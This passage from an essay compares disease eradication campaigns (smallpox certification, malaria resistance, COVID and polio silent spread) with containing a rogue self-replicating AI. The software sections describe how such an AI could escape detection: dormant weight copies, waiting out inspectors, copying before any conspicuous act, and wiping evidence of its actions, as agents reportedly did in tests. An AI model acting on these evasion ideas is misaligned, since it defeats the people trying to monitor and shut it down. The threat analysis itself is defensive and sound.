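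Later commissions also chose which villages to visit, and they favoured areas with poor records or unusual risks. They could declare themselves satisfied or list what a country still had to do. In all, 76 experts from 48 countries took part. The commissions certified 63 of the 79 countries that needed special scrutiny, and other visits and detailed reports settled the remaining 16. Every other country signed a statement that it had been free of smallpox for at least two years. In December 1979 a Global Commission reviewed this evidence and concluded that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide. The World Health Assembly accepted the finding unanimously on 8 May 1980.

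Reports of smallpox continued for years after eradication. *Post-Eradication Operations*, by Fenner and colleagues, counts 131 that reached WHO headquarters between 1980 and 1986. None was smallpox; chickenpox accounted for 54 and press errors for another 42.

### Why silence counted as evidence

A short calculation shows why two years without a case meant something. Suppose smallpox survives unseen somewhere, and each case has a chance p of coming to the authorities' notice. If detection of one case is independent of the others, the chance that a chain of n cases escapes notice altogether is

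(1 − p)^n.

If surveillance misses nine cases in ten (p = 0.1), the chance that it misses every case is about 0.35 after 10 cases and 0.005 after 50. With a new generation every two weeks, even a chain of only one case per generation would produce about 50 cases in two years.

This figure is the chance of silence if a hidden chain exists. To find the chance that one does exist, officials also need a starting estimate. Suppose they begin by thinking there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden chain. After 50 undetected cases' worth of silence, Bayes' rule gives

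(0.2 × 0.005) / (0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8),

or about 0.1 percent.

A long wait can make up for weak surveillance. By the time a commission visited western Africa in 1976, most special surveillance there had lapsed, but nearly six years had passed since the last known case. That is about 150 generations of infection, so an unbroken chain of transmission would have produced at least 150 cases. A system that detected only 3 cases in 100 would have had about a 1 percent chance of missing them all, and a real chain would need far more cases to survive. Fenner and colleagues reason that the virus would soon run out of people to infect in a remote, thinly populated area, while in a town so many people would fall ill that somebody would notice.

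The calculation assumes that cases are detected independently. That assumption had already failed in the 1970 outbreak at Amayo, in Nigeria, where people were hiding the disease and the same concealment hid many cases at once. Searchers eventually found 48 cases there. If each had had an independent one-in-ten chance of detection, the probability of missing them all would have been about 0.006. Some people may have fallen ill after the girl whose illness led searchers to the town, which would make the failure to detect the outbreak earlier less surprising.

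Let q be the chance that an entire chain lies in a blind spot of this kind. The chance of silence becomes

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n,

which never falls below q, however long the wait. If q = 0.05, then 50 cases with p = 0.1 still leave a chance of about 0.055. The only remedy is to look into the blind spot by another route. A chief could suppress a report, for example, but could not remove the scars from children's faces. This is a good reason for having used so many kinds of evidence and for sending outsiders to the districts with the worst records.

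The calculation also requires an infection that must keep spreading to survive. Smallpox did, so each month without a detected case added to the evidence that it was gone. Polio can circulate without being noticed, which makes p very small. An infection that could lie dormant for two years would pose a different problem, because n would stop growing.

### What certification did not cover

The Global Commission certified that people had stopped catching smallpox from one another, not that the virus was extinct. Fenner and colleagues thought that nobody could in practice ensure that every laboratory freezer in the world was free of the virus, or enforce a rule requiring this.

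Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in 1978, less than a year after Maalin's illness. The virus had leaked from a laboratory on the floor below, according to Origins, a history publication at Ohio State University. Parker had been vaccinated in 1966 but died on 11 September. One other person caught the disease. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory and had served on the commissions for Afghanistan and Pakistan, died by suicide. The Global Commission treated the outbreak like a case from abroad, so the outbreak did not delay certification.

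The WHO had already begun to reduce the number of laboratories holding the virus. In 1975 it started writing to governments and to 823 laboratories, and it identified 75 laboratories with stocks, as Fenner and colleagues recount in *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*. That count was too low, because several laboratories declared in good faith that they had none and later found some. Most agreed to destroy or hand over their samples, and others did so because of the Birmingham outbreak. By the end of 1983 only two official stocks remained, in Atlanta and Moscow.

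Forgotten smallpox samples still turned up in 1979, when laboratory staff in California and a visiting commission in Tanzania each found some. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, describes six freeze-dried vials from the 1950s that were found in 2014 in a laboratory at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland.

Stored virus has also restarted outbreaks. In parts of northern China, practitioners called variolators deliberately infected people with material from smallpox patients, which usually caused a milder illness and left them immune. They kept the material with honey in sealed jars and renewed it each year by infecting family members who were not yet immune. People infected this way set off outbreaks in the 1960s, the first about six years after the last reported cases in the area. The WHO did not learn of these outbreaks until 1984.

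The two-year rule would have failed in that area. If the variolators infected only one relative a year, n would have been 6 after six years. With p = 0.1, the authorities would have had about a 53 percent chance of noticing none of those infections. The Global Commission certified China without knowing about the jars. Its conclusion was still right, because the authorities had removed this source of infection in the 1960s and no cases had followed.

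### The stocks and the recipe

In 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying the two official stocks of smallpox virus in October 1987, but the WHO has repeatedly postponed this. Asher reports that supporters of destruction think scientists can use the virus's published genome for research and make vaccines without the virus itself. A 2010 review for the WHO concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. Opponents of destruction want to study how the virus interacts with the immune system, and argue that someone else may have an undeclared sample. The possibility of an undeclared sample is a strong reason to have good drugs and tests ready, but it justifies keeping the official stocks only if developing those drugs and tests requires live virus.

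The stocks remain for now. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee reached a consensus that WHO should retain the virus for research on smallpox preparedness and on mpox, a related disease. The World Health Assembly endorsed this position in 2024 and plans to review it in 2029, or sooner if necessary.

Destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good. Fenner and colleagues suggested in 1988 that molecular biologists could rebuild the virus from cloned fragments of its DNA, though they thought such an effort "misguided". In 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The WHO committee noted in 2021 that a laboratory in one country had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its genetic sequence before the first reported case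 there.

According to The Scientist, Inger Damon, a poxvirus specialist at the CDC, and colleagues wrote that synthetic biology and published genomes made the final destruction of variola "problematic". Think Global Health points out that undergraduates can now study the synthesis of viral genomes, a subject for Nobel laureates two decades ago. But a sequence cannot start an outbreak by itself. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) discusses smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile about 500 years ago, and explains that recreating the virus would take deliberate laboratory work.

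### What anyone could certify about software

The calculation can still help with an AI that is spreading, because each computer it enters gives defenders another chance to notice it. If a generation lasts an hour, 50 generations pass in about two days, so two days without a detection could be as informative as two years without a case were for smallpox. However, it is much less safe to assume that the chances of detection are independent. Copies of the same system are likely to hide in the same way, and a method that defeats a security scanner on one computer will probably defeat that scanner elsewhere. A chain of a thousand copies may then be little more likely to be detected than a single copy, so q, the chance of a blind spot, matters most.

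A dormant copy, by contrast, could be just a file of weights on a disk, with the code needed to run it. While dormant it infects nothing, so n = 0. Since (1 − p)^0 = 1, defenders would detect nothing whether or not the copy existed. Someone who initially puts the chance of a hidden copy at 20 percent should still put it at 20 percent after two years without a detection, unless other evidence has turned up. The vials in Maryland likewise sat unnoticed for about sixty years without causing a case.

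Stored software could also be harder to wait out than stored virus. When researchers tested material from variolators in Afghanistan, the longest-lived sample still contained live virus nine months after collection, and the others had lost theirs long before. A digital file does not weaken with age, although disks fail and people erase them. A program can restart at a set time or when it receives a signal, whereas a person has to open a vial. An AI could learn how long inspectors planned to wait and stay dormant for longer.

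Inspectors could still certify something narrower, that they examined particular machines on a particular date, using a stated method, and found no active copy. If they chose the machines at random, they could also estimate how common copies were elsewhere. If a share f of all machines has an active copy and inspection never misses one, the chance that m randomly chosen machines are all clean is (1 − f)^m. This falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/m, so a clean sample of 3,000 machines would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 had an active copy.

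That would be useful for estimating the size of an outbreak but inadequate for declaring it over. Among a billion computers, 1 in 1,000 is a million, and a single surviving copy could be enough to restart the outbreak. If inspections detect only half the copies on the machines they examine, the limit from the same clean sample rises to about 1 in 500.

A developer might be able to certify something stronger about a closed model. If complete and trustworthy records showed that its weights had never left the company's servers, there would be no outside copy to find. Certifying from records resembles the WHO's register of laboratories more than its search for patients, and it has the same weakness, because an honest laboratory can be mistaken about what it has in storage.

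Once a model's weights have left the developer's control, no inspection could establish that every copy was gone. Copies might remain on disconnected backup drives, on computers whose owners refused access, or in countries that would not cooperate. If the weights are public, anyone could download them again even after a perfect search.

The Global Commission advised countries to stop routine vaccination, but it asked the WHO to store enough vaccine for 200 million people in case smallpox had survived or somebody reintroduced it. A certificate that a rogue AI was gone would be far less certain, so defenders would have to keep patching and monitoring computers even after every known copy had disappeared.

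## Malaria, where the targets became resistant

In 1955, twelve years before the intensified smallpox campaign began, the World Health Assembly voted to eradicate malaria, a disease caused by single-celled *Plasmodium* parasites and spread by *Anopheles* mosquitoes. The Global Malaria Eradication Programme ran until 1969 and left malaria in place across most of the tropics. Where malaria came back after a successful campaign, the main cause usually seems to have been that people had stopped spraying and searching for cases. Mosquitoes also evolved resistance to DDT, the insecticide on which the plan depended. This resistance contributed to the programme's failure and is a common explanation for it.

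### A plan with a deadline

DDT's great advantage was that it lasted. Workers sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where it killed resting mosquitoes for months, so they had to return only once or twice a year. The previous insecticide had to be sprayed every week.

The malariologist George Macdonald used a mathematical model to show why killing adult mosquitoes worked so well. A mosquito can pass on the parasite only if it survives for roughly ten days after picking it up. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 percent live that long, but if spraying cuts daily survival to 70 percent, fewer than 3 percent do. Halving the number of mosquitoes by draining marshes would only halve transmission.

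*On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes the four phases WHO prescribed. After a preparatory phase came an "attack phase", in which teams sprayed every house in the malarious area and aimed to stop transmission by the fourth year. Once confirmed cases fell below 1 per 2,000 people in a year, a country could stop spraying and enter "consolidation", when staff looked for and treated the remaining cases. After three years without a locally caught case, WHO could certify the area, and the ordinary health service took over surveillance.

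The programme had a time limit because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT. Scientists had found resistant mosquitoes in Greece in 1951, and the programme's supporters argued that the world should eradicate malaria before its most effective tool stopped working. The planners therefore knew that their target would change, and hoped to finish before it did.

The campaign's leaders planned little for delays. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how they thought further research unnecessary, discouraged local changes to the plan and dropped older measures such as draining marshes. Nobody was clear on how to organise surveillance that could find the last cases. The leaders of the smallpox programme later learned from this and gave countries principles and examples instead of directives.

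*The Global Health System* credits the malaria campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich, but notes that the campaign excluded much of sub-Saharan Africa from the outset. The United States, which had supplied more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should try to control it instead. It kept eradication as the ultimate aim and, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, has never officially abandoned that goal.

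### How a fixed measure breeds resistance

Suppose that one mosquito in a million carries a mutation that helps it survive DDT. Before anyone sprays, the mutation is useless and may even be a handicap. Once spraying starts, suppose that 60 percent of the resistant mosquitoes live long enough to breed, against 40 percent of the ordinary ones. The survivors pass on their genes, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes grows by half in every generation. After n generations it is

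1.5^n / 1,000,000.

With ten generations a year, about one mosquito in a thousand is resistant after 17 generations, or less than two years. A survey of a hundred mosquitoes would probably find no resistant ones. Half are resistant after 34 generations, and more than 90 percent after 40. The spray appears to work for most of that time and then fails within a year or so. Resistance spreads because the spray kills the susceptible mosquitoes, not because individual mosquitoes learn to survive it.

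Behaviour can evolve in the same way. A mosquito that leaves the house straight after biting avoids the DDT on the walls, so it can survive even where the DDT would still kill it on contact. If it inherited that habit, its offspring will tend to survive too. In the mid-1960s researchers confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide.

Selection can also favor parasites that diagnostic tests miss. Many rapid malaria tests detect a protein that the parasite makes from a gene called *pfhrp2*. Parasites without the gene can escape detection, and a patient who tests negative may go untreated and infect more mosquitoes. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) lists these parasites among the current threats to malaria control.

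The same arithmetic suggests two remedies. Doctors can combine drugs. If one parasite in a million survives each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion survives both. A country can also withdraw a drug for a time, so that resistance stops being an advantage. After Malawi stopped using chloroquine, then the standard malaria drug, in 1993, the share of parasites with the main resistance mutation fell from 85 to 13 percent in eight years, according to *A thirteen-year analysis of Plasmodium falciparum populations*. The ratio of resistant to sensitive parasites therefore fell by more than a third each year on average. The decline was much slower in Kenya and Tanzania, and the resistant form persisted in Gabon, so a country cannot count on an old drug becoming effective again.

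### From chloroquine to artemisinin

Chloroquine was cheap and safe, and doctors relied on it from the 1940s. Resistance appeared in the late 1950s on the border of Thailand and Cambodia and, separately, in Colombia and Venezuela. *Large-scale survey for novel genotypes of Plasmodium falciparum chloroquine-resistance gene pfcrt* traces its later spread. Resistance reached Indonesian West Papua in the early 1960s, shortly after a programme there put chloroquine into table salt. By the mid-1970s it had reached nearly all of South-East Asia. Doctors reported it in Papua New Guinea in 1976, Tanzania in the late 1970s and the Solomon Islands in 1980.

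A single variant of the resistance gene, of South-East Asian type, spread across Africa, as the title of Ariey, Fandeur and colleagues' *Invasion of Africa by a single pfcrt allele* (2006) indicates. African parasites therefore did not have to evolve resistance themselves, and a rare mutation in a few places was enough to undermine the drug almost everywhere.

Health authorities in most sub-Saharan countries kept chloroquine as their first-choice treatment until the early 2000s, more than two decades after resistance arrived. According to *Longitudinal study assessing the return of chloroquine susceptibility of Plasmodium falciparum*, this resistance caused a significant rise in illness and death among young children in the 1980s and 1990s.

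Drugs based on artemisinin, always given with a partner drug, eventually replaced chloroquine. Parasites with partial resistance to artemisinin take longer to clear from the blood, although the partner drug can still cure the patient. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* lists four African countries with confirmed partial resistance: Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania. At least eight have confirmed or suspected resistance, and WHO sees possible signs that the partner drugs are becoming less effective too. Of the 53 countries that report on mosquito resistance to pyrethroids, the main insecticides on bed nets, 48 have confirmed it.

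Manufacturers and health agencies have changed their tools in response. CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain* reports that 75 million of the 181 million treated nets distributed in 2024 contained an added ingredient to counter pyrethroid resistance. Researchers have also developed a combination treatment without artemisinin. Even so, malaria caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, and cases rose by about 9 million from the year before. Resistance is one possible reason for the rise. Another is underfunding, since funding that year covered only 42 percent of what WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) says the global targets required.

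### Sri Lanka after 1963

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, seemed an ideal place to eradicate malaria. It was an island with one main species of malaria mosquito, which usually rested indoors after feeding, and its postal service could deliver blood samples to the central laboratory within a day. Cases fell nearly to zero before rising again.

| Year | Malaria cases |
|---|---:|
| 1946 | 2.8 million |
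| 1953 | 91,990 |
| 1958 | 1,037 |
| 1963 | 17 |
| 1964 | 150 |
| 1969 | 537,700 |
| 1975 | 400,700 |
| 1987 | 680,000 |
| 1999 | 290,000 |
| 2012 | 23 (caught locally) |
| 2013 | 0 (caught locally) |

In April 1963 the campaign stopped all spraying except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months. Spraying resumed in the affected places, but *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* recounts that the authorities had grown complacent and disbanded many of the spraying teams. They also cut funding and surveillance. Nájera and colleagues write that the surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration and did not use thirty years of knowledge about when epidemics tended to return.

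The order of events is evidence that this lapse caused the resurgence. DDT had just helped to bring cases down to 17, so most mosquitoes were probably still vulnerable to it when spraying stopped. Nobody found DDT resistance on the island until 1969, when the epidemic was already under way.

The rate of growth also suggests that better surveillance could have prevented the disaster. Cases multiplied about 3,600-fold between 1964 and 1969, or roughly fivefold each year. If about ten generations of infection fit into a year, each case caused on average only about 1.2 new ones. Preventing an extra 15 to 20 percent of infections would have been enough to stop the growth. (The average hides a faster rise during the epidemic itself, when more would have been necessary.)

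Sri Lanka had already recovered from a similar mistake. In 1954, as cases fell, the authorities reduced spraying. Malaria rose, and they quickly sent the spraying teams back, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*. The main difference in the 1960s seems to have been that the authorities responded slowly.

Resistance helps explain why the country could not repeat that recovery. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* reports that DDT no longer worked when spray teams returned, but *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* reports that renewed control markedly reduced cases before the 1975 epidemic. Both could be true if DDT had lost only part of its effect. The authorities may also have first stopped spraying partly to prevent resistance.

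Other causes are harder to assess. Eleven of the 17 cases in 1963 came from abroad, so the parasite was still arriving from outside the campaign's reach. People were also moving around the island for mining and farming. Karunaweera and colleagues include carriers without symptoms among the possible causes, but few records survive and nobody preserved mosquitoes or parasites from the period. A survey in 1960 had found no infected infants, which was good evidence that transmission had nearly stopped but did not rule out adults who had carried the parasite for years.

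### Resistance and neglect elsewhere

Sri Lanka's experience was typical. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, collected 75 cases from 61 countries in which malaria rose again after a campaign had suppressed it. Published accounts attributed 68 of them at least partly to a weakened programme, and 24 to resistance or another technical problem. In Garki, Nigeria, a trial reduced the share of people infected to less than 5 percent, but it returned to around 50 percent when the trial ended. Resistance isn't needed to explain that return, because the measures reduced the number of new infections per case only while they were in place.

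India's resurgence was far larger. Annual cases had fallen to about 100,000 in 1965 but reached 6 million by 1976. American aid had ended, and DDT supplies fell more than 30 percent short in 1965 and 1966. Mosquito resistance to DDT was widespread, but DDT still had some effect and other insecticides worked.

These counts do not measure exactly how much each cause contributed. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes were supported by detailed analysis, though these showed the same pattern, with 27 concerning weakened programmes and 3 concerning technical problems. The review also covers only places where a campaign had first succeeded, so it cannot show how often resistance prevented that initial success. The causes also interact, since DDT was among the cheapest insecticides and resistance forced programmes to buy more expensive ones. Nicaragua's programme failed in 1960 when resistance coincided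 with a shortage of money.

Weak health services made all of this worse. Spraying teams needed to visit only twice a year, but finding the last cases required clinics, laboratories and permanent staff. Malaria also lacked several features that made smallpox possible to eradicate. People can carry the parasite without symptoms, one common species can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse months later, and recovery does not give lifelong immunity. Because of these other problems, the failure of the global programme does not clearly show how much adaptation alone can harm a campaign.

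### Elimination with changing tools

Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria. It replaced DDT with the insecticide malathion in 1977 and changed its drug policy as resistance spread. A new national plan in 2008 combined early treatment, a search for carriers without symptoms, and spraying and other mosquito control only where they were useful. WHO certified the country malaria-free in 2016, and Xinhua's *Sri Lanka marks decade as malaria-free country* (2026) reports that it has continued surveillance and kept malaria from re-establishing since.

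By December 2025 WHO had certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free. Many of the earlier ones had never had very intense malaria, but Timor-Leste, certified in 2025, had about a million people and 223,000 cases in 2006 (Philipp, *How Malaria in Timor-Leste Was Defeated*, 2026). Bhutan had nearly 40,000 cases in 1994 and has had no locally caught cases for three years (Herriman, *Bhutan*, 2026). Elimination also tends to last. Cohen and colleagues found that only four of 50 programmes that had achieved it later suffered a resurgence.

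These countries had to notice when a tool was failing and replace it, but they did not have to stop the mosquito or the parasite from evolving. They also had years to respond. Sri Lanka took eight years to switch insecticides after it found resistance to DDT. Mosquitoes and parasites adapt through chance mutations and selection over many generations, whereas an opponent that reasons could try another method within a single encounter. Defenders against such an opponent would need alternatives ready before the first tool failed.

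## SARS, COVID-19 and polio: spread from people without symptoms

Resistance took years to weaken the malaria campaign, but spread from people without symptoms can defeat a response in its first weeks, because health workers cannot isolate people they do not know are infected.

### One coronavirus stopped, another not

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) appeared in southern China in November 2002 and spread to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada early the next year. By July 2003, when WHO announced that the outbreak was contained, about 8,100 people had fallen ill, of whom about 800 died. With no vaccine, health workers isolated patients, listed the people each patient had met, and quarantined those contacts until it was clear whether they were infected. The virus later escaped from several laboratories. A leak in Beijing in 2004 led to nine cases before the same methods stopped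 the virus again.

COVID-19, caused by a relative of the SARS virus, appeared in late 2019. Most governments began with isolation and contact tracing but could not stop the spread. WHO has since recorded more than 770 million confirmed cases and about 7 million deaths, and the true totals are higher because many infected people never took a test. According to Thompson, Bansal and colleagues in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, one key reason SARS ended while COVID-19 still circulates is that a substantial share of COVID-19 infections come from people who have no symptoms at the time.

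Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) report in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that the amount of virus in a SARS patient peaked five to ten days after the illness began, and that investigators had not confirmed any infection from people without symptoms. Late in the Hong Kong epidemic, patients were still waiting two days or more before entering hospital, but isolation worked because most of them had not yet reached their most infectious days.

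COVID-19 had no such delay. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* attributes 48 percent of spread to people who had not yet developed symptoms and another 3.4 percent to people who never did, assuming that about 18 percent of infections cause no symptoms. If the proportion is 31 percent, the shares become 47 and 6.6 percent, so silent spread accounts for just over half in either case. In the paper's model, the virus still infected more than a quarter of the population when everyone with symptoms was isolated immediately. A lower estimate by Ferretti and colleagues, cited in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, puts spread before symptoms at between a third and a half, but it is based on only 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other.

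The incubation period runs from infection to the first symptoms, and the latent period runs from infection to the time when a person can infect others. If the incubation period is shorter, doctors can isolate a patient before any spread begins. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* places SARS in this group and COVID-19 in the opposite one, where people can infect others before they have symptoms. It suggests that this difference may be why SARS was so much easier to control.

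### The θ threshold

Fraser and colleagues turned this difference into a rule, before COVID-19 existed. R0 is the value of R in a population where nobody is immune and nobody responds. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the share of that transmission which happens before the infecting person has symptoms, or comes from people who never develop any. Suppose that every patient enters perfect isolation the moment symptoms appear. This prevents all the later infections, but the earlier ones have already happened, so each case still causes R0 × θ new infections. The outbreak shrinks only if

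R0 × θ < 1, or equivalently θ < 1/R0.

Two infections with R0 = 3 spread equally well without a response. If θ = 0.1, each case causes 0.3 new ones under perfect isolation, and the outbreak soon dies out. If θ = 0.5, each case causes 1.5 new ones, and the outbreak keeps growing even though the health workers do equally good work.

Isolation is never perfect. If it prevents a share ε (epsilon) of the infections that would follow the first symptoms, each case causes

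R0(1 − ε + εθ)

new ones. This is the earlier condition for a shrinking outbreak, with s = ε(1 − θ) as the share of infections that the response prevents. However good the isolation is, s can never exceed 1 − θ. With R0 = 3, s must exceed two-thirds. If θ = 0.1, isolation that is about 75 percent effective is enough, but if θ = 0.5, even perfect isolation prevents only half of all infections.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four infections. Multiplying the two estimates for each infection gives the number of new infections per case that would still occur under perfect isolation.

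| Infection | R0 | θ | New infections per case under perfect isolation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SARS (Hong Kong) | 2–4 | under 11% | under 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 0–2 |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21, no lower limit | 30–50% | 0.6–1 if R0 is 2 |
| HIV | 1 to about 5 | over 80% | 0.8–5 |

SARS falls well below the threshold. HIV is usually above it, even though it spreads less readily than smallpox, because people with HIV can feel well for years while infecting others. The upper limit for influenza comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where the virus could probably spread more easily than in a city. Even so, Fraser and colleagues expected influenza to be very hard to control by isolation and tracing.

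Perfect isolation would contain smallpox if R0 were 4, but might not if R0 were 10. Both values are higher than the spread that teams saw in West Africa, probably because many people there already had some immunity. Fraser and colleagues, who counted patients as symptomatic from the appearance of the rash, concluded that isolation with effective tracing would readily control smallpox even at an R0 of 10. Their calculation did not include a vaccine, so the real campaign had a further advantage. Their result also contradicted the more pessimistic 2002 model by Kaplan, Craft and Wein, which Fraser and colleagues thought had assumed far too much spread before symptoms.

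These are best-case results. The model assumes that everyone mixes equally and that patients are isolated without delay. Any delay has the same effect as a larger θ, since patients keep infecting people until they are isolated.

Measuring θ in the middle of an outbreak can also mislead. Suppose each case causes 1.5 infections before symptoms and 1.5 afterwards. If isolation cuts the second figure to 0.5, the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms rises from 50 to 75 percent, although the virus is the same and the outbreak is growing more slowly. The threshold should be calculated using the value of θ from before the response began.

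For software, the equivalent of a symptom is the first sign that defenders notice. Suppose each copy of a self-replicating AI would set up five more if left running. Shutting copies down on detection would contain the outbreak only if each had made fewer than one new copy, on average, by then. Unlike a virus, which does not choose when its host falls ill, an AI system could put off every conspicuous act until it had finished copying itself. Nearly all of its spread would then happen before detection (θ close to 1). AI agents have already wiped evidence of their actions in tests. Against such a system, defenders would have to look for the copying itself instead of waiting for damage.

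### What tracing and testing add

When a patient falls ill, contact tracers try to find the people whom the patient infected before being isolated, and quarantine them before they can infect anyone else. If R0 = 3 and θ = 0.5, perfect isolation alone leaves 1.5 new infections per case. If tracers also quarantine a share t of those newly infected people in time, the figure falls to 1.5(1 − t), which is below 1 when t exceeds one-third.

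One-third is a minimum, because some contacts will have infected others before tracers reach them. Tracing also has to start from somebody with a recognisable illness, so a chain of people without symptoms can continue unnoticed. Fraser and colleagues found that tracing matters most at intermediate values of θ, because isolation is enough at low values and neither measure helps at very high ones. At intermediate values, where isolation was more than 90 percent effective, tracing cut the remaining transmission by up to a factor of four.

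COVID-19 fell in this middle range, but people typically infected others only about five days after catching the virus. Suppose someone falls ill on a Monday, takes a test on Tuesday, gets the result on Wednesday and gives the tracers a list of names on Thursday. By then, a friend infected the previous Saturday may already be spreading the virus. With smallpox, the friend would usually not fall ill for another week. Governments tried to save time with phone apps that recorded contacts automatically, but Thompson and colleagues note that these had mixed success. They also warn that containment can fail once cases exceed the capacity for testing and tracing, as happened to the smallpox teams in Bihar.

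Laboratory tests can find infected people who feel well, so mass testing reduces undetected spread. Thompson and colleagues credit South Koreans' wide acceptance of testing and tracing with limiting deaths early in the pandemic, when Italy and the United Kingdom needed harsher restrictions. Taiwan quarantined arrivals and traced contacts strictly. It recorded seven deaths in 2020, among 23 million people, and went more than 250 days without a known local infection. New Zealand closed its borders and ordered most people to stay at home, then went about 100 days without known local spread. It had 25 deaths among five million people by the end of 2020.

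So COVID-19 was controllable in some places for a time, though nowhere by isolation and tracing alone. Border controls kept new infections from arriving faster than tracers could handle, and lockdowns restricted people who were not known contacts of anyone infected. Both became less effective as the virus evolved. If a new variant doubles R0 from 3 to 6 and θ stays at 0.5, tracers have to stop two-thirds of the remaining infections instead of one-third. New Zealand gave up elimination in October 2021, during a Delta outbreak, and China did so in December 2022, when Omicron was spreading. The delay still saved many lives in New Zealand, because most adults received a vaccine before the virus became widespread.

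### Searching for polio in sewage

Silent spread is even more common in polio, a viral disease that people catch mainly through contaminated food and water. It causes paralysis in about one infection in 200, according to a WHO figure in Newsday. Most other infections cause no symptoms, but the people infected can still pass on the virus. Isolating paralysed children therefore does little to stop an outbreak. Health workers cannot vaccinate in a ring around infections they cannot detect, so the campaign has to vaccinate nearly all young children. Pakistan's nationwide round in December 2026 is aimed at more than 45 million children under five, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026).

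Polio surveillance begins with a report of every child who develops sudden limpness in a limb, whatever the suspected cause. Health workers send stool samples to a laboratory because several other conditions look the same. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) counts 53,300 such reports between 1 January and 11 August 2026. By then laboratories had linked 130 of them (about one in 410) to a spreading poliovirus, and about 9,400 still awaited a final classification.

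Polio can spread undetected for a long time even if every case of paralysis is investigated perfectly. If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, the chance that 50 infections cause none is about 78 percent. That chance drops below 5 percent only after about 600 infections. For a smallpox programme that noticed only one case in ten, the chance of missing every case would have dropped below 5 percent after 29 cases.

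Sewage offers a second source of evidence. Infected people shed the virus in their faeces whether or not they feel ill, so a sample from a drain can reveal an infection among the thousands of people who live upstream. WHO's figures for wild poliovirus in Pakistan show what this adds. (The right-hand column includes some samples from healthy children and contacts of patients.)

| Year | Paralysed patients | Positive samples from sewage and other sources |
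|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 1 | 65 |
| 2022 | 20 | 41 |
| 2023 | 6 | 127 |
| 2024 | 74 | 648 |
| 2025 | 31 | 663 |

In 2023 the number of patients paralysed by polio fell by more than two-thirds, but the number of positive sewage samples tripled. The next year, 74 people were paralysed. The comparison is rough, because laboratories also find more virus when they sample more places, but sewage testing clearly gave the better warning. It can also reveal a virus far from any known patient. Germany had positive samples for wild poliovirus in 2025 but no cases of paralysis.

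A positive sewage sample identifies a neighbourhood but not the infected person, so the usual response is to vaccinate every young child in the area. This costs more than vaccinating a patient's contacts. Sampling also requires drains and staff who can reach them safely.

### Nigeria in 2016

In September 2015 WHO removed Nigeria, which had recorded no wild polio case since July 2014, from its list of countries where wild polio was endemic. In August 2016 laboratories confirmed wild virus in two paralysed children in Borno, a north-eastern state where the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of large areas. Investigators eventually found four cases.

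Poliovirus accumulates mutations at a fairly steady rate, so laboratories can estimate how long ago two samples had a common ancestor. The closest known relative of the 2016 virus came from Borno in 2011, which meant that line of infection had continued undetected for about five years.

The virus probably went undetected for five years because the paralysed children lived where nobody could examine them or send a sample to a laboratory. Polio's low rate of paralysis is unlikely to explain the gap, since five years of continuous spread would almost certainly have paralysed several children. Waiting longer cannot make up for missing surveillance. Two years without a detected case was good evidence that smallpox was gone, but here two such periods could have passed while polio was still spreading.

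Vaccinators gradually reached more of Borno, and an independent commission certified Africa free of wild polio in August 2020. Wild virus from Pakistan then caused one case in Malawi in 2021 and eight in Mozambique in 2022, according to WHO. Health workers stopped that outbreak, but countries that had eliminated polio had to keep vaccinating and searching for the virus.

### Wild polio in 2026

Wild polio came close to disappearing in 2021, when WHO recorded six cases worldwide, but it remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026, twice its total for 2025, and its health authorities blame the return of many refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan had 12 cases by early December, down from 31 in 2025. Four of the 12 were in Bannu district, where poor security has kept vaccinators from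 reaching some children. Together, the two countries had already passed their 2025 total of 52.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Annual Report* sets a target of certifying the world free of wild polio by the end of 2026. The initiative, a partnership that includes WHO and UNICEF, cannot meet that target while children are still catching the virus. WHO declared the international spread of polio a public health emergency in May 2014, and the initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* shows the resulting measures still in force twelve years later.

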